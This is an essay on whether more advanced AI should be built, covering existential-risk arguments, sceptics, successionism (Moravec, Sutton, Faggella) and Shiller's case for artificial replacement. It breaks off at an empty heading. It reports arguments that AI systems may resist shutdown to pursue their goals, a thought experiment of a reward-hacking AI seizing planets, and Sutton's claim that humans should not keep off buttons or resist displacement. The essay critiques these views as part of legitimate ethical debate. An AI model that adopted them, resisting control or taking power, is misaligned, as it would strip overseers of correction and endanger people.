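# Should more advanced AI be built? The ethics of celebration and of precaution

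## The question and the terms it is argued in

The ethics of building advanced AI concerns whether people ought to create artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses human beings. Those who hope for such systems expect them to cure diseases, end poverty and speed up science. Those who fear them (and some people do both) think they might kill everyone, or leave human beings alive but with no say in what happens next. If both outcomes are possible, building the technology might be admirable, work that a good person should want to help with. It might be merely permissible, so that nobody has grounds to object or a duty to join in. Or it might be wrong, even for a builder who means well and expects success.

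This moral question is related to two factual ones: whether anyone will build such systems, and how likely disaster is if they do. On the first, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation gives its owner such a large advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The economist Noah Smith, who quotes Vinge on his blog Noahpinion, thinks that frightened governments could slow AI down but not stop it completely. Even if both men are right, that does not make it permissible to take part, just as a burglary is still wrong if someone else would have committed it anyway. But inevitability does change the effect of holding back, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may save nobody and lose its influence over the result.

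The odds of disaster are also unsettled. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander himself has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

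People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the ethics. Alexander supports a global pause in AI development, but he rejects the idea that companies and their staff must stop on their own, whatever their rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees sharply in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He opens mildly, saying that anyone who goes on building a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, but he heads one section with the claim that building it is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong as a kind of act and not only because of its results. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on much of the policy. Pinker and Alexander dispute what AI is and how dangerous it could become, yet Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire with a serious point, observes that both men think AI dangerous, want regulation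 and oppose a ban. This overstates their agreement a little, since Alexander supports a pause, but they agree enough to show that a person's forecast about AI does not determine their view of what should be done.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is based more on usefulness than on mental qualities.

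Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that the word has no precise definition, and writers often add other properties to it. The news site Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, includes self-improvement. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, describes systems so much smarter than humans that we could not hope to contain or control them. If a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, nobody can coherently propose to build a safe one, so it is better to leave control out of the definition and argue about it separately.

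Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue either the aims its makers or users intend, or good aims. A system that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned in the first sense but not in the second. A misaligned system could do harm without hating anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, compares this to builders who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, though they have nothing against the ants.

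An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. The second part of this definition would include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, and might include a permanent failure to develop technology that would have let people flourish. Someone who believes that machines could carry on everything worth having might deny that human extinction is a loss on this scale.

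The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the usual case that AI poses such a risk, and it runs on three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to a human in the mental abilities that matter for taking over the world.
2. People can achieve this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its makers ensure that its goals fit human values, such a machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

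In support of the first premise, he argues that evolution produced the human brain by a crude local search and is very unlikely to have found the best possible design. If all three premises are true, continuing to build more capable systems without solving alignment risks the end of humanity. The premises are all factual, so a conclusion about what to do, whether "stop" or "build it carefully", also requires a view about which losses count and how to weigh them against the gains.

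### Whose lives count

Two views differ on how to count people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by its effects on particular people, here those already alive. On an impersonal view, we count the value of all lives, including those of people who would not otherwise exist.

A hypothetical community has 100 people, each of whom can expect 40 more good years. If they don't build advanced AI, they live out those years, and ten more generations follow, each of 100 people who live 80 good years. If they build it, new medicine gives each of the original 100 people 100 more good years instead of 40, after which the AI causes human extinction.

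| | Good years for people now alive | Good years for later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AI alone | 4,000 | 80,000 | 84,000 |
| Build it | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Two people can agree about every fact in the table and still disagree about whether to build more advanced AI. Someone who holds the person-affecting view looks only at the first column and prefers to build it, while someone who holds the impersonal view looks at the total and prefers not to.

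The impersonal view sometimes favours building over caution. Suppose that the AI systems are conscious and that, after the humans are gone, they enjoy a million good years between them. If those years count, the impersonal total favours building, even if the machines kill all 100 people on the first day. In that case, the person-affecting view would condemn the project outright. Both views have unwelcome implications. Taken strictly, the person-affecting view gives no weight to the misery of people not yet conceived. The impersonal view can require the living to give up decades of life for the sake of people who would have missed nothing had they never existed.

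### From Butler to the autumn of 2026

The two opposite reactions to machines that surpass us are much older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, bred by humans and evolving far faster than animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote. For much of the letter he seems to admire them. He predicted that they would be free of jealousy and avarice, and would rule people roughly as people rule horses and dogs, on the whole kindly. But he then called for a war to the death, in which every well-wisher of his species should destroy every machine. If this was impossible, he argued, our servitude had already begun. It is hard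 to tell how much of this he meant, but the letter contains a welcome for such machines, a call to prohibit them and the worry that they are inevitable.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make,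 provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is an early statement of the alignment problem. Good still favored building the machine, and he opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building it early. By 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), he had come to suspect that "survival" should read "extinction".

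For decades after that the question mattered little in practice, because nobody knew how to begin. By the autumn of 2026 people inside the leading companies were treating it as a decision about their own work. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives"; *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his post. Later that month, according to Singal, OpenAI decided on safety grounds not to release its latest model. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and asked the industry to stop assuming that it is inevitable.

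It is unclear whether Good's explosion is near. On Noahpinion, Smith contrasts the views of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and the technologist Ramez Naam. METR guesses, partly from data that outsiders cannot see, that AI itself accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80 per cent. Naam replies that AI still automates only short stretches of research, and that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. Smith thinks the answer depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

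### Those who reject the premise

Some critics think the question rests on a fantasy. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible, that scaling up large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) will not be nearly enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a trope futurists have peddled since the 1960s. In a 2018 interview with Quillette, Pinker called general AI "probably an incoherent concept", because intelligence exists only relative to goals and the knowledge needed to attain them. He argued that a machine that turned people into paperclips to pursue a single goal would be stupid, and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. He also said that people who fear machines will take over confuse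 intelligence with a will to power. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he still calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous but grants that AI has real dangers.

In his reply to that letter, Alexander says that his argument needs no special theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, the process that made it so is still running, and nobody has a good reason to think it will stop just short of the human level. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on a given test, much like the general factor in human IQ tests. In response to the charge of incoherence, he cites a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is still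 bigger than a person, even though a snake can be long but thin and people can be tall or fat.

The cruise ship comparison seems to answer well the claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. It is a weaker reply to Newport, who can accept the comparison and still deny that present methods will produce AI smarter than humans. Alexander also expects progress to level off eventually, but he denies that anyone knows where. Newport, however, asserts a limit for present methods in that post without arguing for it, and critics who said progress would stop at earlier models have a poor record. In 2022, Pinker and others were debating whether bigger models would get past failures like GPT-3's. That model could not reliably add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could.

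Häggström gives the standard answer to Pinker's point about the will to power. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and almost any such goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on and has plenty of resources. A machine could therefore resist control without wanting to dominate. Häggström admits that this argument is not a proof. Pinker's other assurance, that a sophisticated society would never empower a dangerous system, has become harder to rely on, partly by his own account. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reports that he now admits he underestimated language models and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight.

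Philip Ball objects to the framing. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of its own genius, and that journalists defer to its warnings as they once deferred to its promises. Alexander answers the related charge of corporate hype by saying that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a fair answer about motives, but it doesn't fully answer Ball, who also asks why AI researchers should be the only experts anyone consults.

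These sceptics all still hold the builders responsible. Newport calls OpenAI's experiments negligent and wants outside intervention, but he accuses the builders of doing avoidable damage in pursuit of what he considers a fairy tale, rather than of gambling with everyone's lives.

Anyone who judges the project takes a position on what counts as progress, which could be longer and better human lives, more knowledge, or the appearance of greater minds, human or not. They also have to decide what matters about humanity, whether the people now living, the species, or qualities such as reason and kindness that a machine might one day share. Butler's two voices agree that the machines will be greater than we are, but disagree about whether that is a reason to make way for them. Someone also has to answer for the risk, who could be the engineer, the company, the government that allowed the work,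 or the public that never had a vote on it. People who say the technology is coming anyway can end up holding no one responsible.

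## AI as humanity's successor: Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that intelligent machines would take over from human beings and argued that we should think of them as our descendants. He was serious, though Samuel Butler may have been joking when he called machines our successors. Moravec's view is now usually called successionism, which holds that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence. Its best-known defenders today are the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that succession is inevitable and encourages people to welcome it, and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who would welcome it only if the successor deserved to take over.

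### Descent without genes

Moravec's argument starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. Culture, which includes languages, recipes, mathematics and songs, passes from person to person through speech, books and now computers. An adopted child can inherit her parents' language, trade and sense of humour without inheriting their genes.

For most of history, culture needed human bodies to carry it. Moravec thought this dependence was weakening, because machines did more of the work of keeping culture going each year. He expected them eventually to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help, so that culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover, borrowing the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals and that DNA later displaced them. Moravec expected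 DNA to be "out of a job" once machines displaced it in turn.

Moravec also identified people with the pattern of activity in their brains and bodies, not with the material that carries it, so a faithful copy running on a computer would still be the same person. On this view, the human body is only a container for the person. He complained that when people die, their genes usually survive in relatives, but much of what they spent a lifetime learning disappears. *No Loyalty to DNA*, the novelist Brad Leithauser's review of the book, described Moravec as asking readers to redraw the tree of life so that its deepest division would be between organic and inorganic life, rather than between plants and animals.

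Moravec describes a future in which machines have usurped the human race, but he denies that this amounts to oblivion, because the machines are our progeny. How comforting this is depends on which parts of our culture they inherit. A machine that inherited all of our engineering and none of our kindness would still carry on much of human culture. According to the description on the bookselling site AbeBooks, Moravec wrote in his later book *Robot* that the machines would "share our goals and values". The case for welcoming them depends on that prediction, which he made about machines that nobody had built.

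### Sutton's argument that succession is coming

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He explained why he expects succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
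2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Patel accepts all four steps, but some of them are open to doubt. Countries that disagree about almost everything can still agree on one thing, as they did in 1987, during the Cold War, when they signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer (though those chemicals were probably easier to give up than AI would be). The fourth step is also only loosely true of people, since the world's best mathematicians don't command its armies. It fits differences between species better. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but they survive only where people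 let them. A superintelligence would by definition beat us at strategy and persuasion as well as mathematics, so the chimpanzee comparison seems closer to me, and I'd grant Sutton the step. But "over time" sets no deadline, and even if the outcome were certain within ten thousand years, people would still have to decide whether to bring it about within ten.

Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the claim that AI will replace us. If everyone freely chose a brain implant and the species slowly changed, his prediction would have come true without AI replacing anyone. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the term "AI successionism" for a related reason. Many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to supplant our species but reject AI as the heir, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with minds uploaded to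 computers.

### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

Up to this point Sutton has only made a prediction. He tells Patel that he wants to be realistic about where we are and then ask how we should feel about it. He encourages people to feel positive, arguing that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds and that success would be a triumph for science and the humanities.

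He then asks listeners to take the universe's point of view instead of the human one, and divides its history into four stages: stars, planets, life, and now designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence comes about. We would understand a mind that we had designed, so we could change it faster and in more ways, and it could go on to design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this stage. He says we can choose whether to see the new minds as our offspring or as alien and horrifying. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes another statement, in which he grants that the machines may "displace us from existence" but still holds that "we should not resist".

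Even if AI will inevitably succeed humanity, that alone is no reason to welcome it. Everyone dies, but that doesn't mean we should close hospitals. Trying to prevent a bad outcome may be pointless if it is certain, but people can still delay it, soften it or regret it. An employee of a big AI lab told Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), that he saw no alternative to rule by AI once superintelligence exists, but that this was not the outcome he preferred.

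Sutton therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that whatever evolution produces next is better than what came before. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, seems to have assumed something like this at a birthday party in 2015, when he called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution; Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes the story from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. But the fact that a step is natural is no reason to think it desirable. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, and has produced both parental love and wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. Cosmic evolution will also naturally reach a stage when the sun is hot enough to boil the oceans, and I don't know of anyone who thinks that desirable.

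In his four stages, Sutton ranks designed minds above replicated ones partly because we understand what we design, but engineers don't design today's most capable AI systems in that sense. They design a training process, which sets billions of numbers inside the system, and they can only partly explain what those numbers do. The same is true of large systems that learn by trial and error, the method Sutton himself favours. By his test, these systems are closer to replicated things, such as children, than to designed things, such as buildings.

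A more promising premise is that the successors will have at least as much as we do of what makes life worth living. If that were true, and if it did not matter who had these goods, we would have a reason to welcome the successors. (Whether even an excellent successor could make up for the loss of humanity is a separate dispute.) But Sutton does not really argue for this premise. He admits that succession could turn out well or badly. When Patel points out that we would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were human, Sutton replies that most people have never had much say over nation states or atom bombs. He adds that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad" and is therefore open to change. Faggella's podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with Sutton, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

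Most people have little control, but that is very different from having none. Rulers need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people have sometimes refused. A ruler with sufficiently capable machines, or a ruler that was a machine, would not need people. Patel answers the point about the bad state of the world with the example of Russia in the early 1900s, where someone who was sick of the tsar still had good reason to ask what sort of change was on offer.

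### The off button

Sutton also objects to trying to keep AI under control at all. In a Wall Street Journal interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". In 2025 talks, he likened calls for central control of AI to calls for central control of people and traced both to fear. He told Patel it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, since other people want different things and this leads to conflict.

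We can tell whether a fear is accurate or a prejudice only by examining the thing feared. Being afraid of a stranger because of his accent is a mistake, but being afraid of an untested reactor may not be. The complaint about aggression also applies to the builders, because whoever makes a superintelligence settles the future for everyone else, including people who did not want it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, made this point more harshly in response to Page and Sutton in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He accused them of wanting to play dice with humanity's future and said it should be a crime to build AI systems that could overpower us and are designed to have their own self-interest.

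Late in the conversation with Patel, Sutton says it is very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people, a condition his critics could welcome. I am not sure how this fits with the rest of his view. People can refuse a voluntary change, but it is hard to see how anyone could refuse a succession that is inevitable and that they ought not to resist.

### Faggella's worthy successor

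Faggella, who works in AI market research, agrees that humanity will not stay in charge forever, but unlike Sutton he sets a standard that a successor can fail to meet. He says the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society from a WIRED report).

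Faggella has two main criteria for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, or nobody would be there to enjoy what it achieved. It must also have autopoiesis. Biologists use this word for a living thing's ability to produce and maintain itself, and Faggella extends it to cover a mind that keeps evolving and discovering new powers, experiences and kinds of value. He calls this expanding stock of powers "potentia". David Shapiro, who no longer believes in succession, guesses in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that potentia means something like "the spark of life". He reads Faggella as saying that we have a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside.

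In June 2025 Faggella invited about 100 people to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco for a symposium on the idea. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he boasted on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". He said he held the event because people at the big labs know that AGI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it. One speaker, the writer Ginevera Davis, argued that it may be impossible to translate human values into AI, and that builders should aim for systems that can seek out deeper values nobody has found yet. Faggella called the current race to build AGI reckless.

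A second symposium followed that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. A reporter who attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) found employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that the flame may be the most precious thing in the universe, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further than we can and produce joys and forms of value that we cannot imagine.

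The audience applauded loudly, but Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed and argued for AI as a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told the Vox reporter that people should merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, and accepted that only some of us would survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

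It's hard to know how common such views are. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people hold them but that those few are very influential.

The image of the torch supports replacement less well than Faggella needs it to, because one torch can light another and stay lit. If consciousness is precious, that might be a reason to create conscious machines alongside people. It is a reason to replace people only if the two compete for something, such as space or energy, and the machines make better use of it.

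### Would a more intelligent successor be a better one?

The successionists whom Vox describes believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, a natural thought since we tend to associate wisdom with intelligence. In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom denied that the two must go together. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this idea, which is also behind Häggström's answer to Pinker, the "orthogonality thesis". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other.

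The argument for the thesis is that intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at finding means to ends. An agent can use knowledge of the world to predict the results of its actions, but that knowledge doesn't determine what it wants. Suppose two engineers train the same learning program on chess, one rewarding it for winning and the other for getting checkmated as fast as possible. Both versions will become very good at what they are rewarded for. Sutton's own account of intelligence is similar. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", and Sutton told Patel that he likes this definition, which doesn't favour any goal over another.

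The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so engineers might still reliably give their systems good goals, or the usual training methods might tend to produce them. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and that anyone who really grasped them would feel moved to act on them. Their argument needs all three claims. I find the last one the least convincing, since a con artist can know exactly how much his victims will suffer and use that knowledge to choose them.

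*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky, argues that a capable successor whose goals differed only slightly from ours could make the future nearly worthless, because human values have many parts and losing a single one could be enough. Its main example is boredom. A mind with almost every human value but no dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time.

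A company that wanted to speed up science could produce such a successor by accident. Suppose it builds a research AI and rewards it with one point for every new true statement that it proves and adds to an archive. At first the AI proves deep theorems, which lead to better medicines and cheap energy, and grateful people put it in charge of laboratories and then factories. But a deep theorem takes it a day of computing, while a sum such as 4,001 + 7 = 4,008 takes a billionth of a second. It switches to sums, because it can prove about 86 trillion of them in the time it needs for one theorem and will never run out. To prove more, it turns the cities and then the other planets into computers, and it designs better versions of itself to run them. Pinker would call this machine stupid, but it makes no mistakes about how to earn points. It could write an excellent essay on why people find the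 project pointless, but it would still go on proving sums, because it gets no points for caring what people think.

This machine was designed and designs other things, which is all that Sutton's fourth stage requires, and it holds all the power. If it has no experiences, it fails Faggella's first test. If it felt a little pleasure with every sum, it would pass the first test but fail the second, because it never finds anything new to value. Faggella's criteria therefore rule out two kinds of worthless future. But they would admit a third machine that is conscious and endlessly inventive, and that creates other conscious minds in order to torment them in new ways. That machine would be much worse than the one doing sums. Faggella would surely reject it too, since he asks for wisdom as well as power, but he would be relying on the ordinary human judgement that cruelty is bad, which is not part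 of either criterion.

### What successionists can say back

Sutton answers that human values are not a fixed standard either. When Patel suggested giving AI good values as we would give them to children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He said children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. A Roman senator would also find many of our values strange, but we don't think we should have kept his values.

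This is a good reason not to fix every detail of our present morality in place forever, but it does not show that every change would be good. Yudkowsky's essay anticipates this argument. To call a change an improvement, we need a standard, and the only one we have is in human heads. We count the end of slavery as progress because we care about suffering and fairness, which the Romans also cared about, though too narrowly. Even trying to appreciate alien minds draws on human values like curiosity and tolerance. And human values have so far drifted only among creatures who all feel pain, get bored and mostly love their children, whereas a machine that values doing sums lacks that common ground with us.

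The AI researcher in New York gave another answer, that machines which learn from our writing inherit something of us. This updates Moravec's idea of descent without genes, and I find it somewhat persuasive. Language models reproduce much of human moral thinking, probably more than most people expected of machines in 2009. But a system can describe our values well without being guided by them, as the example of the machine with its excellent essay shows.

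Sutton can't rely much on this answer. He told Patel that language models merely mimic people, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede those built on human knowledge. He pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor by using no human knowledge. If he is right about the technology, the machines that take over will be the ones that learned least from us, and they would be our heirs only in the sense that they came after us and got what we owned.

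Faggella can agree that most possible successors would be worthless, since that is why he wants criteria. Those criteria make him more cautious in practice than his parties suggest. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so by his own standard nobody could yet justify a transfer of power. But his definition also leaves the final judgement to people, who must "gladly prefer" the successor, even though he thinks their values are too narrow to guide the future. If he is right about their values, their preference is weak evidence that a successor is worthy, and if they can judge a successor well, human values are a better guide than he allows.

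### How far the comparison with children goes

Most parents would be horrified by an off button for their child, partly because pressing it would kill someone they know has feelings and a life to lose. Nobody knows whether an AI has either. Parents also don't need the button. A two-year-old in a rage can't do much damage, and by the time he is strong enough to do some, people have spent years teaching him to consider others, which his human brain was ready to learn. If he grows up violent anyway, we restrain him, for life if necessary, and few people regard this as a failure to love the next generation.

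Patel uses the comparison more modestly and, I think, more usefully. Good parents let their daughter choose her own career, but they try to make her honest and unwilling to do harm. Applied to AI, this is an argument for working on alignment before giving machines power. It also leaves the builders responsible for the result, just as a father would be if he knew his son might well become a killer and did nothing because the future is not ours to control.

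Evolving into a successor is also different from being replaced by one. The blog post *why i am not a successionist* illustrates the difference. Our ape ancestors gradually evolved into us. Suppose instead that chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas had become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The llamas might run the planet better, but the chimpanzees would have no descendants. Moravec would reply that shared culture can substitute for biological kinship, which is plausible for an adopted child but much less so for the llamas.

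Finally, parents don't love their children for being superior. They would still love a slow child, and they don't owe their home to a neighbor's child who is brilliant. When Sutton calls AIs our offspring, he appeals to a love that ignores merit, but his argument for letting them take over depends on their being more intelligent than we are. If AIs really are our children, we may owe them care and a decent start in life, but it does not follow that they should take over while we are still here.

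## Would replacing humanity be a loss? Shiller's argument and its critics

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can create beings who are conscious, happy and kinder than we are, the decent thing to do is to die out and leave the planet to them. Hardly anyone would regret keeping power from a machine that turned the planets into computers for doing sums, but it is harder to say what would be wrong with the heirs Shiller describes.

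Shiller's critics give two kinds of reason for preserving humanity, partial and impartial. A partial reason depends on who you are. If two children are drowning, the mother of one has a reason to save her child first, but a stranger does not. An impartial reason applies to everyone, so the mother and the stranger both have a reason to call for help. If every reason to preserve humanity is partial, humans might be entitled to carry on, but an impartial visitor from another planet would have no reason to hope they did.

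### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love.
2. They will be able to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if different people are born as a result.
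4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial lives.
5. Humanity can die out without much harm to anyone alive at the time.

Shiller takes the first two assumptions for granted, and he says sceptics can read the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, with an example about climate change. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for a century and ruins the climate for people born in 2150. The coal boom also affects where people work and whom they marry, so the people born in 2150 would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the coal has made none of them worse off. Most of us think burning it was wrong anyway, which suggests that we should not choose the worse future, whoever lives in it. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts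 this should also choose the better future when doing so requires little sacrifice.

Someone might accept the first duty and reject the second, just as a tenant must not wreck his flat but doesn't have to renovate it. Shiller answers that we judge the tenant by the state of the flat when he moved in, whereas the far future has no such starting point because what it is like depends entirely on our choices. This seems right about some choices, but people have always had human children, and continuing to do so looks like a very clear starting point.

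The fourth premise matters more than it may seem to. Suppose an island can support either 1,000 humans with lives that score 6 out of 10 or 5,000 artificial people with lives that score 9. The artificial population has more well-being both in total (45,000 against 6,000) and on average. But if the island had room for both, keeping the humans would raise the total to 51,000. The average would fall from 9 to 8.5, but a rule against lowering the average would also imply that moderately happy couples in a very happy country should not have children. So if there is plenty of room, the case for extinction mostly disappears, at least until the artificial population has grown enough to fill it.

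Shiller also replies to some objections. One is that hardship gives life depth. He answers that designers could include the right amount of it, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. Another is that medicine might one day perfect human beings. He expects that building new minds from scratch will be easier, and notes that even perfect humans would need farmland. A third is that variety is valuable. He replies that artificial people could vary more than we do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Some readers will find a reason to doubt his premises in a footnote, where he adds that it is about as plausible that we should replace all other animals too, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

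### Dying out and being killed

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Under his proposal, people would have artificial children instead of human ones, and the last humans would live out their lives among artificial companions. He grants that couples may have a right to choose human children, and he does not claim that humanity would act wrongly by refusing to be replaced.

The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if people stopped having children, calls this kind of ending a "dying-extinction" and contrasts it with a "killing-extinction". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, human extinction is bad only if the process is bad, because it involves suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, the absence of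 humans afterwards is also bad. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a further-loss view, and thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and so condemns the murder of eight billion people but doesn't object if everyone freely decides to be childless.

Shiller's argument supports only a voluntary end to humanity, so a company whose AI might kill everyone can't cite it in its own defense. Voluntary choices also seem unlikely to end humanity. According to Torres, the smallest population that could sustain the species may be as low as 150 people and is perhaps no higher than 40,000. The Amish number in the hundreds of thousands, have large families, and seem unlikely to switch to artificial children. Without coercion, then, humanity would shrink a great deal but not end.

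People who hold a further-loss view don't automatically oppose replacement either. Torres points out that some of them define humanity broadly. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originates on Earth, so by his definition good artificial heirs would count as humanity and their replacing us would not be extinction. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) asks why extinction seems worse than the billions of deaths that will happen anyway, and suggests the key difference is that people who die in the ordinary way are survived by others. Shiller's last humans would also be survived, by artificial successors who might miss them and look after their graves. If replacement is still a loss, we must lose something that even excellent survivors could not supply.

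### Speciesism, and the quarrel between Page and Musk

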